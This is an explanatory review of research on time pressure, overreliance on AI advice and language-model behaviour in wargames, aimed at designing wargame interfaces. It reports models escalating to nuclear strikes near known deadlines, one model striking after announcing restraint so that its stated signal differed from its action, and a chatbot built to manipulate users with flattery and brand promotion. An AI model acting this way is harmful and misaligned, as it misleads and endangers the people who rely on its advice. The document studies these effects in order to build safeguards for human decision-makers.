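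Their haste did little harm in this task. A person who spent 41 seconds on each alien could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points. Someone who answered first would treat about 22 aliens and score about 17 points. When a job consists of many small decisions, relying on an AI that is usually right can be a sensible response to a deadline. But a wargame turn usually has a few large decisions, and players can't make up for a lost convoy by approving more plans.

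Some people were much more prone to overreliance than others. Those who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, but personality questionnaires barely predicted who would overrely. In an exploratory analysis of the timed mixture group, the more overreliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they gave their own answer first. The other half did about as well either way, but worked faster when they saw the advice immediately.

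### Habits that outlast the timer

In the earlier experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that after a timed shift, people kept working quickly in the next untimed one. This made the untimed shifts a poor comparison, so the second experiment assigned each person to only one condition.

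Practice could also have made people faster, since the later shifts came after more puzzles, but practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Untimed shifts in the first experiment averaged 48 seconds per puzzle. People in the second experiment also worked for 20 minutes, and those who never saw a timer averaged 76 seconds per puzzle with immediate advice. However, the two experiments used different people, and only the first had breaks.

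If the same thing happens in a wargame, a blue team that begins with a 15-minute turn might rush through a later 60-minute turn. A researcher who compared the two could wrongly conclude that turn length makes no difference.

### When hurried people keep their own answer

In an experiment reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that time pressure did not increase overreliance on AI advice. They gave 485 people reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. About half had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had no limit.

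The time limit made the problems harder, lowering accuracy on a question without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who consulted it followed that answer 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed right answers less often under the limit, 67.4% of the time compared with 80.3%, though some of that drop may come from people who ran out of time.

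One explanation is that people who chose to open the chatbot already followed its advice so often that time pressure could hardly increase the rate. Consulting it also took some of the 30 seconds, whereas Swaroop's participants had the advice in front of them.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it occurs. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Cao, Gomez and Huang in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance, presumably because they already had an answer and little time to change it.

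Hurried people may therefore tend to keep whichever answer they have when time runs out. Someone who began with the AI's recommendation would keep it, while someone who had already decided would keep their own answer, as the Vincennes crew may have done. This does not explain Shaw and Nave's result, because their participants did not have to answer first.

### Ten minutes or thirty

A task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* is much closer to planning. Zhi, Kumar and Lee asked 393 people to act as city councillors, decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case, and justify their decision in an essay. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical. The documents conflicted and varied in relevance and trustworthiness.

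Half the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so the formula for time pressure gives 0.5 for the 10-minute limit and −0.5 for the 30-minute limit. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented information, writing errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

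| Access to the chatbot | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who had to wait for it when the time limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30 minutes. The evidence that the pattern changed with the time limit is strong (p < 0.001). However, at 10 minutes, neither group with early access scored significantly higher than people who had no chatbot, and at 30 minutes, no difference between essay scores was significant on its own. The harm is clearer in recall, where people who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it.

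Bad advice probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers tested the chatbot and found no case in which it misrepresented a document. More likely, people who started with the chatbot stopped looking for arguments. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not already supplied. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who worked alone first came up with about two more of these arguments. People who had the chatbot from the start came up with 0.28 more if they lost it after the first third and 0.07 more if they kept it. They also opened fewer documents while writing.

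The groups that had the chatbot in the first and last thirds are especially useful to compare, because they had it for the same length of time and differed only in when they had it. In the 30-minute version, the early group still had 20 minutes alone after losing the chatbot, but seems to have made less use of them. Of the experiments on time pressure, this one comes closest to varying the speed of an AI adviser, since some people could get help at once and others had to wait until two-thirds of their time was gone.

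### Why thinking first can fail

Zhi's 10-minute results show how cognitive forcing can go wrong when it requires people to form a plan before they see the AI's, an approach that the alien experiment alone might suggest for all wargame players. The late group worked alone for nearly seven minutes and then had the chatbot for about three. In those three minutes, its members added only 0.68 arguments on average, and 38% described making little or no use of the chatbot. They scored lower on average than people who had no chatbot, though that difference was not significant.

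The two experiments are compatible if thinking first works only when people have time to finish a first answer. Most people could solve an alien puzzle in about a minute, but few could read seven documents and reach a decision in seven minutes. A blue team with 15 minutes to choose a port might also run out of time with its own plan half finished and the AI's unexamined.

But a higher essay score doesn't necessarily mean better thinking, because the score rises with the number of arguments, including those a person took from the chatbot. After 10 minutes, people in every group could recall only about two of the seven documents, so the higher scores did not come with better knowledge of the evidence. If a wargame's sponsor wants to learn how officers reason, a short list of the players' own arguments may be more useful than a longer list from the AI.

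When people had enough time, getting the chatbot late also made their essays less one-sided. In the 30-minute version, the average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 for people who got the chatbot at the end and 4.41 for those without it, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added some in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned.

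Participants seem to have been largely unaware of these effects. They rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of when they had access to the chatbot. Asking wargame players in a debriefing questionnaire how carefully they had thought could miss a similar difference.

### Programmers with one hour or four

People also appear to hand more work to AI under a tighter deadline when the task takes hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recruited 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes. A language model then divided each recording into steps and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. A programmer who took 60 steps on work estimated to need 100 without AI has an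 offloading score of 0.4.

The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four hours (p = 0.018). Programmers with one hour used the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. The one-hour group also rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%) and used it less for planning.

This fits the idea that deadlines make people accept more AI advice with less questioning. But the experiment was designed to test the new score, and Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that a good measure of reliance would rise under time pressure. Several older measures, including the share of code written by AI, showed no significant difference. The offloading score also depends on a language model's estimate of work that nobody did.

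A high reliance score doesn't mean the programmer was wrong to rely on the AI. When programmers were tested on their own finished code, those with higher reliance scores gave only slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.145). Some heavy users knew their code well, and several of them said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. In a wargame, a player could similarly use an AI adviser to learn how a naval blockade works, then make the plan without it. An analyst who only counted requests to the adviser couldn't distinguish this player from one who had the adviser make the plan.

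### Specialists who move towards the AI's number

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists did this for 20 images, and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they assessed half the images with a 10-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

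The researchers measured the weight that a specialist gave to the AI's estimate as:

weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A specialist who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and 1 means adopting it. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the specialist's first estimate and the AI's estimate gave a similar result, with the coefficient on the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

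Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring that grows stronger under time pressure. But the measure may exaggerate the anchoring, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. A specialist who ignored the AI might still move from 20% to 30% after two weeks, and would also get a weight of 0.5. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise the weight further. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the shift was due to the AI.

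The researchers counted automation bias when a specialist first placed a sample on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and exactly as often with the countdown as without it. The researchers do not consider it the main effect. In another 29 cases, a specialist followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. Otherwise, the specialists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong.

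Like the cadets' percentages, the 7% is a share of all assessments, so specialists must have followed misleading advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. In the 38 cases, their errors averaged 28 percentage points from the true value under the countdown and 19 points without it, but each condition had only 19 cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good. In this experiment, the AI reduced the specialists' average error under the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2 points. More experienced specialists gave the AI's estimate less weight, which would protect them when it was wrong but make them somewhat less accurate when it was right.

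### The time people think AI saves

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people know how long a task will take with AI. The 1,237 participants faced no deadline; 401 predicted how long short tasks would take, and 836 carried them out, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The 24 tasks included finding spelling errors, summarising an article and naming Olympic medallists.

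People expected AI to save them 68 seconds per task on average. Their predictions for working alone were accurate to within three seconds, but tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than they predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on harder tasks, such as naming ten medallists, but no significant time on easy ones, such as naming one.

GPT-4o replied in less than three seconds on average, so a faster model could have saved little time. People spent almost all the time writing requests and reading and using the answers. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took 111 seconds longer than those who worked alone. The model's answers to that problem were often long and hard to follow.

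Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Participants found the tasks less demanding with AI, even when they finished no sooner. The study covers only tasks under five minutes, so it can't show whether people make the same mistake about a plan that would take a staff several hours. AI saves much more time on some longer tasks, as it did in the Air Force trials.

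This kind of error could put wargame players under unintended time pressure. If a director allows two minutes to question the AI adviser and read its answer, but the job takes three, the pressure is 0.33. Players could make the same mistake by leaving a question about the mines until the last two minutes of the turn.

### From one person's task to a team's turn

The experiments resemble different parts of a wargame turn.

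| Experiment | Time limit | Is there a right answer? | Similarity to a wargame turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds, not enforced | Yes | Repeated advice of uneven quality |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds | Yes | The person chooses whether to ask the AI |
| Zhi and colleagues | 10 or 30 minutes | No, but researchers can count valid arguments | Conflicting reports and a decision to justify |
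| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 or 4 hours | Partly, since the program must meet set requirements | A long task with many smaller choices |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | Yes | Experts judging uncertain evidence |
| Yu and colleagues | None | For some tasks | Planning how long work with AI will take |

Zhi's finding that early help can narrow people's search for arguments seems the most likely to apply to wargames. Like the councillors, a blue team has to combine conflicting reports into a decision that nobody can look up. The danger would be greatest in long turns, when players would otherwise deliberate the most. The benefit of early help when time is short could also apply, provided the AI adviser has read the reports correctly.

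Players may also plausibly anchor on the AI's numbers when they choose how many escorts to send or estimate how long food will last. A wargame designer can learn little from the exact weight that pathologists gave to the AI, because players have different expertise from pathologists and their AI advisers have different error rates. The overreliance percentages don't transfer well either, because checking a medicine against a list of rules is much easier than checking whether fishermen mistook debris for mines.

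Working in a team could weaken or strengthen any of these effects. A player who hasn't read the AI's plan might suggest the northern port and get the team to consider other options again. But if all five players read the same recommendation in the first minute, they might agree sooner and take their agreement as proof that the plan is good. Experiments on individuals can't show which is more likely.

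Delay matters more when players face an opponent. A programmer who uses the full four hours loses nothing to a rival, but a blue team that takes its time in a continuous game may find that red has closed the port. Players who know this might accept a plan that they would have questioned in a laboratory. They might also trust the plan less, because an intelligent enemy could have arranged the evidence the AI relied on.

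Wargame players also get less help in learning when to reject advice than some participants in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the bonus and feedback. A blue team may wait an hour for a result, and that result may not show whether the advice was bad.

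## What language models advise when a crisis has a deadline

In some laboratory experiments, people relied more on AI advice when they were hurried. Wargame players who do the same need advice that stays sound as the deadline approaches. A deadline can affect a language model either because the scenario includes one, such as an island's food running out on the ninth day, or because the model has less computing time to answer. Most of the research concerns deadlines in the scenario.

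### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal and an action. These did not have to match, so a model could announce a protest and launch an attack. Each side chose before seeing the other's choice.

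The models picked their actions from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. All-out conventional war scored 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher score generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by accident, and only the side responsible learned that the escalation was accidental.

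Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline after 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew about from the start. If neither side had won by then, the one with more territory won.

| Model | Wins against other models, open-ended → deadline | Average action score, open-ended → deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 → 2 of 6 | 187 → 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 → 3 of 8 | 183 → 180 |
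| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 → 6 of 8 | 78 → 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more under a deadline than the other models did. In open-ended games it was so restrained that its opponents learned they could safely escalate. It reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900.

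On average, the deadline made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as the other two models already were. These averages are rough, because a single all-out nuclear attack counts as much as ten turns of all-out conventional war. Accidents also inflated the figures by twice taking GPT-5.2 to strategic nuclear war, when it had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. Counting those choices instead lowers the median from 900 to about 790, so accidents explain little of the change.

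In one game, a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the fifteenth and last turn. GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted another conventional attack, because for five turns GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced. A human player used to cautious advice from GPT-5.2 might have been just as surprised.

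### How much the deadline explains

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of their regime. The open-ended scenarios, which were about alliances and rising powers, did not mention nuclear weapons.

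The race for minerals is a better test, because its text didn't mention nuclear weapons either. GPT-5.2's highest scores in its two games were 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. This suggests that the deadline mattered, although two games are a small sample and the scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule. Payne adds that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even when told that survival depended on striking first. That would be the best evidence, but he gives no figures for those rounds, and his list of open-ended games includes none with that scenario.

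The rules may also have made escalation sensible. A side that struck hard on the last turn gained territory, and the game ended before anyone could retaliate. A model's recommendation to strike may therefore have suited the game and still be a poor guide to a real crisis, which would continue after the strike.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known end in a much simpler game. Two AI players chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the players knew this in only some of them. War broke out in 52 of 80 games when the players did not know the length and in all 80 when they did. Claude Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 additional wars. It never attacked when the end was unknown, but all its games ended in war when the end was known.

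In their written reasoning, the models often used a textbook argument called backward induction. In the tenth and final period, a player can attack without fear of later retaliation. If both players expect that, they gain nothing from restraint in the ninth period, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Accordingly, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period and only one in the tenth. But in Payne's tournament, half the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. A known end could therefore change an adviser's recommendations at the start of a wargame or only near its end.

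The threatening language in Payne's scenarios may have had a smaller effect. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a response to 76 escalation scenarios. In some versions they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. GPT-5.2 then recommended a nuclear threat or strike 4.2 percentage points more often. Two other models also shifted significantly, by 4.1 and 8.3 points, and the other five did not. These were single multiple-choice questions with no deadline, so the same words might have more influence on a model that has been losing for fourteen turns.

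Jensen and colleagues also asked every benchmark question five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 21% of the escalation prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A player with two minutes left will probably ask only once, see a single confident plan, and miss the disagreement that asking again could reveal.

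### Less time for the model to think

In Payne's games, the deadline was a number of turns, and he did not cut the models' computing time to match. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied the other kind of deadline, where an answer is useless if it takes too long. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 make decisions about simulated laboratory samples, for which the best choice could be calculated exactly. The model answered directly in its fast mode and reasoned first in its thinking mode.

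When the researchers ignored lateness, thinking reduced the average loss from poor decisions by 79%. Most of the fast mode's losses came from choosing more work on a sample when accepting it was best. The prompt gave the time remaining and the length of each step, but the model had to infer that no further step would fit. An AI adviser could make the same mistake by recommending a reconnaissance flight that would return after the convoy had to sail.

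The researchers then imposed a 2.1-second deadline in a version where the only choices were to accept or reject a sample. If an answer was late, the system rejected the sample. When the model used thinking, its late answers would have improved on automatic rejection by about 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.05 for its on-time answers. The deadline removed the model's most useful answers because the model had generally thought longest about the cases where its answers helped most.

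Average quality and average speed can therefore mislead. Suppose half of an adviser's answers arrive in time, and these improve on a team's standing plan by an average of 0.05 points, while the late ones would have improved it by 0.35. The team gains 0.025 points per decision. Multiplying the average improvement across all answers, 0.2 points, by the half that arrive in time would give 0.1, four times the actual gain.

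How much hurrying a model worsens its advice depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions in its fast mode, and Barazandeh and colleagues found no significant improvement when it thought first. Wargame turns last minutes or hours, so an AI adviser can usually think for another minute without delaying the players much.

A shortage is more likely when many teams share one computer. In a separate test, the researchers sent a small language model either 8 or 56 requests at once. With thinking turned on, 79.2% of its answers arrived within 45 seconds when it received 8 requests, but only 1.4% did when it received 56. If every team in a large game asked for a plan at the start of a turn, some might wait much longer than a single team did in rehearsal.

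Telling a model to hurry can also shorten its answer even when it has plenty of computing time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models tested wrote less when the prompt contained urgent wording. The average reduction ranged from 5.5% on the hardest set of questions to 10.6% on an easier one. A blue player who types "we have two minutes" might therefore get a shorter plan, which would be quicker to read but could leave out a warning about mines.

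### An earlier comparison with experts

None of these tests shows whether human experts would have chosen differently. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared experts and older models. The two groups separately played the same game, in which many Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, players recommended when the Americans should open fire and how they should use a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and players had to plan what to do next.

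Accounts of the study give different numbers of experts. The version of *Human vs. Machine* in the 2024 conference proceedings covers 107 experts in 21 teams. The final version, from later that year, covers 214 experts in 48 teams and adds a third model, GPT-4o.

The models and the experts had 21 possible actions across the two moves. In the final version, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts'. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not closer to human choices. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets.

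The players' briefing listed three priorities from the President, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions unexpectedly made it fire at Chinese vessels more often. A model may give the first priority more weight than a commander intended, and a hurried player could easily miss this.

The human and simulated teams differed most in how they reached their decisions. Each model simulated a discussion among six players, who made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change their choices. Newer models may write better arguments, but agreement among several simulated advisers doesn't necessarily mean they have tested a plan the way a human team would.

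### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

A strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what presidents would do is that games between language models provide little evidence about people. This objection matters much less for AI advisers, because they are language models themselves.

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Books and articles on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length, but contain relatively little about ending a war or accepting defeat. To deter adversaries, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They tend to express their doubts only in private, so a model trained on public writing would not learn about them.

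This could explain why no model in Payne's tournament chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. The rules could also explain it. The side with the lower score usually lost territory, so a concession brought a model closer to defeat.

League and Dawson give more importance to the design of the game. In their first set-up, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute chose their own goals and described their moves freely. The AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third set-up, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

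The explicit objective changed the outcome in these few runs, and it may also help explain the effect of Payne's deadlines. In the race for minerals, the models had to hold more territory than their opponent by turn 15 or lose everything. The deadline made that objective urgent, but it would have mattered little without an objective to meet.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the game sets the goals and whether the players choose from a menu. Adding a deadline to half the runs would show whether the deadline has an effect of its own. They also warn that repeating a test with one model measures that model's bias more precisely but doesn't remove it. In their Napoleonic games, for example, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

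### Advice on the last turn

Wargames commonly give each team an objective and end at a known time, and these conditions made some of these models more aggressive. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne expects the findings to matter most as models begin to support human strategists and inform smaller combat decisions, since nobody is proposing to give models control of nuclear weapons.

Suppose an AI adviser has spent three turns recommending escorts and night crossings for blue's convoy. On the last turn, with the port still closed and ten minutes left, it recommends firing first on red's patrol boats. By then the players have good reason to trust it and little time to ask why its advice has changed. They may not realise that the deadline in their own situation report could be the cause.

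None of these studies gave the advice to a human player, so they can't show how often people would follow it. Many players would probably refuse to launch a nuclear strike on a machine's recommendation, however little time they had. A smaller change, such as allowing the escorts to fire from farther away, would be easier to overlook.

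## Changing when and how advice reaches the player

A team that trusts its adviser may have only seconds to notice that the advice has changed. The interface's designers can't lengthen the turn, but they can choose what players see first, what players must do before approving a plan, and how hard it is to question one. Talbert proposes several such safeguards for military targeting, and laboratory researchers have tested some of these and some of their own. Nearly all of them take up players' time, so in a short turn they can add to the pressure they are meant to relieve.

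### Choosing before seeing the advice

In the simplest version, the adviser prepares its plan but keeps it hidden until each blue player has typed in a choice, such as "northern port, because of the mine report". The players therefore have to study the problem before seeing the plan, which they can then compare with their own choice.

The order in which people see information can considerably affect their opinions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone saw customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, each of which could be positive or negative. Whichever came first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still change an opinion formed by the summary, but a summary that came second could not change one formed by reviews. People often underestimated how much the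 summary had influenced them. These results may not carry over from shopping to a blockade wargame, but showing players the raw reports before the adviser's summary adds no reading time if they were going to read the reports anyway.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice almost stopped withholding judgement and grew more confident, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for correct answers only partly reversed this. The form for a player's first choice should therefore include a "not enough information" option, so that players can ask for a reconnaissance flight before the advice makes the question look settled.

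The wider evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. A 2021 experiment tested three versions, in which people answered before seeing the advice, waited for it, or saw it only on request. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), these versions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) adds that people also followed correct advice less often and did no better than people without an AI.

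Forcing measures did worse in a later study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three such measures failed to reduce the effect of that bias. The measures failed most clearly among people who get little enjoyment from thinking hard. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern in the 2021 experiment, where people already inclined to reason things through benefited most.

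Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues used alien puzzles that came with rules for checking an answer, whereas in the psychiatric task a bias against a group of patients is hard to see in a single case. Judging the fishermen's report is more like the psychiatric task. Nobody has tested this explanation, though, and training people to force themselves to think again has had mixed results even without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses and a course in forcing strategies that did not.

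Answering before seeing the advice can also entrench a mistake. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. A blue player who has overlooked the mine report and chosen the southern port may stop reviewing that choice once the AI adviser recommends the same port, even if its recommendation also fails to account for the report.

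Answering before seeing the AI's advice added only seconds to an alien puzzle, but it takes much longer when the first answer has to be a whole plan, as the city councillors' 10-minute essays suggest. Asking the player for only a port and one reason keeps the added time short.

### Hiding the adviser's confidence

Talbert proposes a milder rule. The analyst sees the AI's recommendation immediately, but its confidence score appears only after the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. A blue player would read "send the convoy to the southern port" and mark whether that seems right before seeing the 92% confidence score. This adds a click and a second glance, but it makes the player think about the recommendation before the score can sway them.

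But the recommendation stays visible throughout, and it is probably a stronger anchor than the score. The score can also be useful. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on estimating house prices in which seeing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. Showing the score late could keep most of that benefit, because the player can still use it to decide how far to revise a first judgement.

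Delaying the score only works if the score predicts accuracy, because a misleading score still does harm when it appears later. The scores in the Georgia Tech naval game were not built to predict accuracy.

The wording of the score may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people doing a medical task how reliable an AI's recommendations were, stating the figure either as accuracy or as a risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to protect people from the AI's bias, and a warning such as "wrong in one case out of five" takes no longer to read than "80% accurate".

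### Showing what else was possible

Neither measure helps a player if the adviser has already discarded the better port. To avoid the triage trap, the adviser has to show competing options and its uncertainties. The screen would then list both the northern and southern ports, with a note that nobody has confirmed the mines are there.

This matters more against an intelligent opponent. Talbert cites reports that in large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, decoys and misleading movements drew the attackers' strikes, and the attackers lost about half their forces. If red had planted the fishermen's report, an adviser that offered only one plan would not show blue that the plan depended on the report.

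If a team needs 5 minutes to judge a full plan, adding a second full plan doubles the work. The adviser could instead summarize the second plan in a single line, such as "northern port: one day longer, no reported mines", which might take 10 seconds to read. The team could ask for the full plan if the option looked promising, but it would still be trusting the adviser to describe the option fairly.

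The adviser can state its uncertainty without delaying players if it works while they make their first choice. It could answer the same question five times and report that three of its answers favoured the southern port. The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues suggests that such splits are common. Even five identical answers would be weak evidence that a plan is right, because a missing weather report would distort all five.

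Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested another way to expose what a plan leaves out. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging whether its draft was ready. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder, while combining the two exercises may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a game director who chose safeguards based on players' preferences could easily pick the wrong one. For blue, a useful question would be what the plan assumes, and a good answer would be that the channel is clear.

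An adviser can also describe the situation without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended an action, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI's advice took the form of a descriptive flag. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for any interface measure, because the study included professionals and changing the wording adds no steps. However, players who read "unconfirmed report of mines in the southern channel" still have to make the plan themselves.

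### Making it easy to object

Talbert writes that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. He wants questioning to be as easy as approving, with quick access to the underlying evidence. In the blockade game, a "question" button next to "approve" could open the satellite image and the fishermen's report. Unlike the other measures, this one should save time by making checks quicker.

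The effort of checking a recommendation probably matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. Across its five studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

The button should lead to evidence, because more text from the AI can increase overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that an AI's written reasoning increased overreliance in tutoring decisions, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

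Players may also ignore a button that is easy to use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. Participants could flag any manipulative reply, but 80% never flagged one.

A separate program that watched the conversation and warned people at the right moment helped more. It reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, although they did not flag more replies. Blue might also gain more from a second program that posts "this plan does not mention the mine report" than from a button. Such a message needs careful timing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted another task but paid much more attention to the same warnings at a quieter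 moment.

### One sentence and a second person

Talbert proposes that commanders briefly state why a target meets the criteria at that moment, and pause the strike if they can't. Blue's commander might write, "South tonight, because the food will run out before we can sweep the channel." This makes it harder to approve a plan without understanding it, because a commander who has only skimmed the plan will struggle to give a reason.

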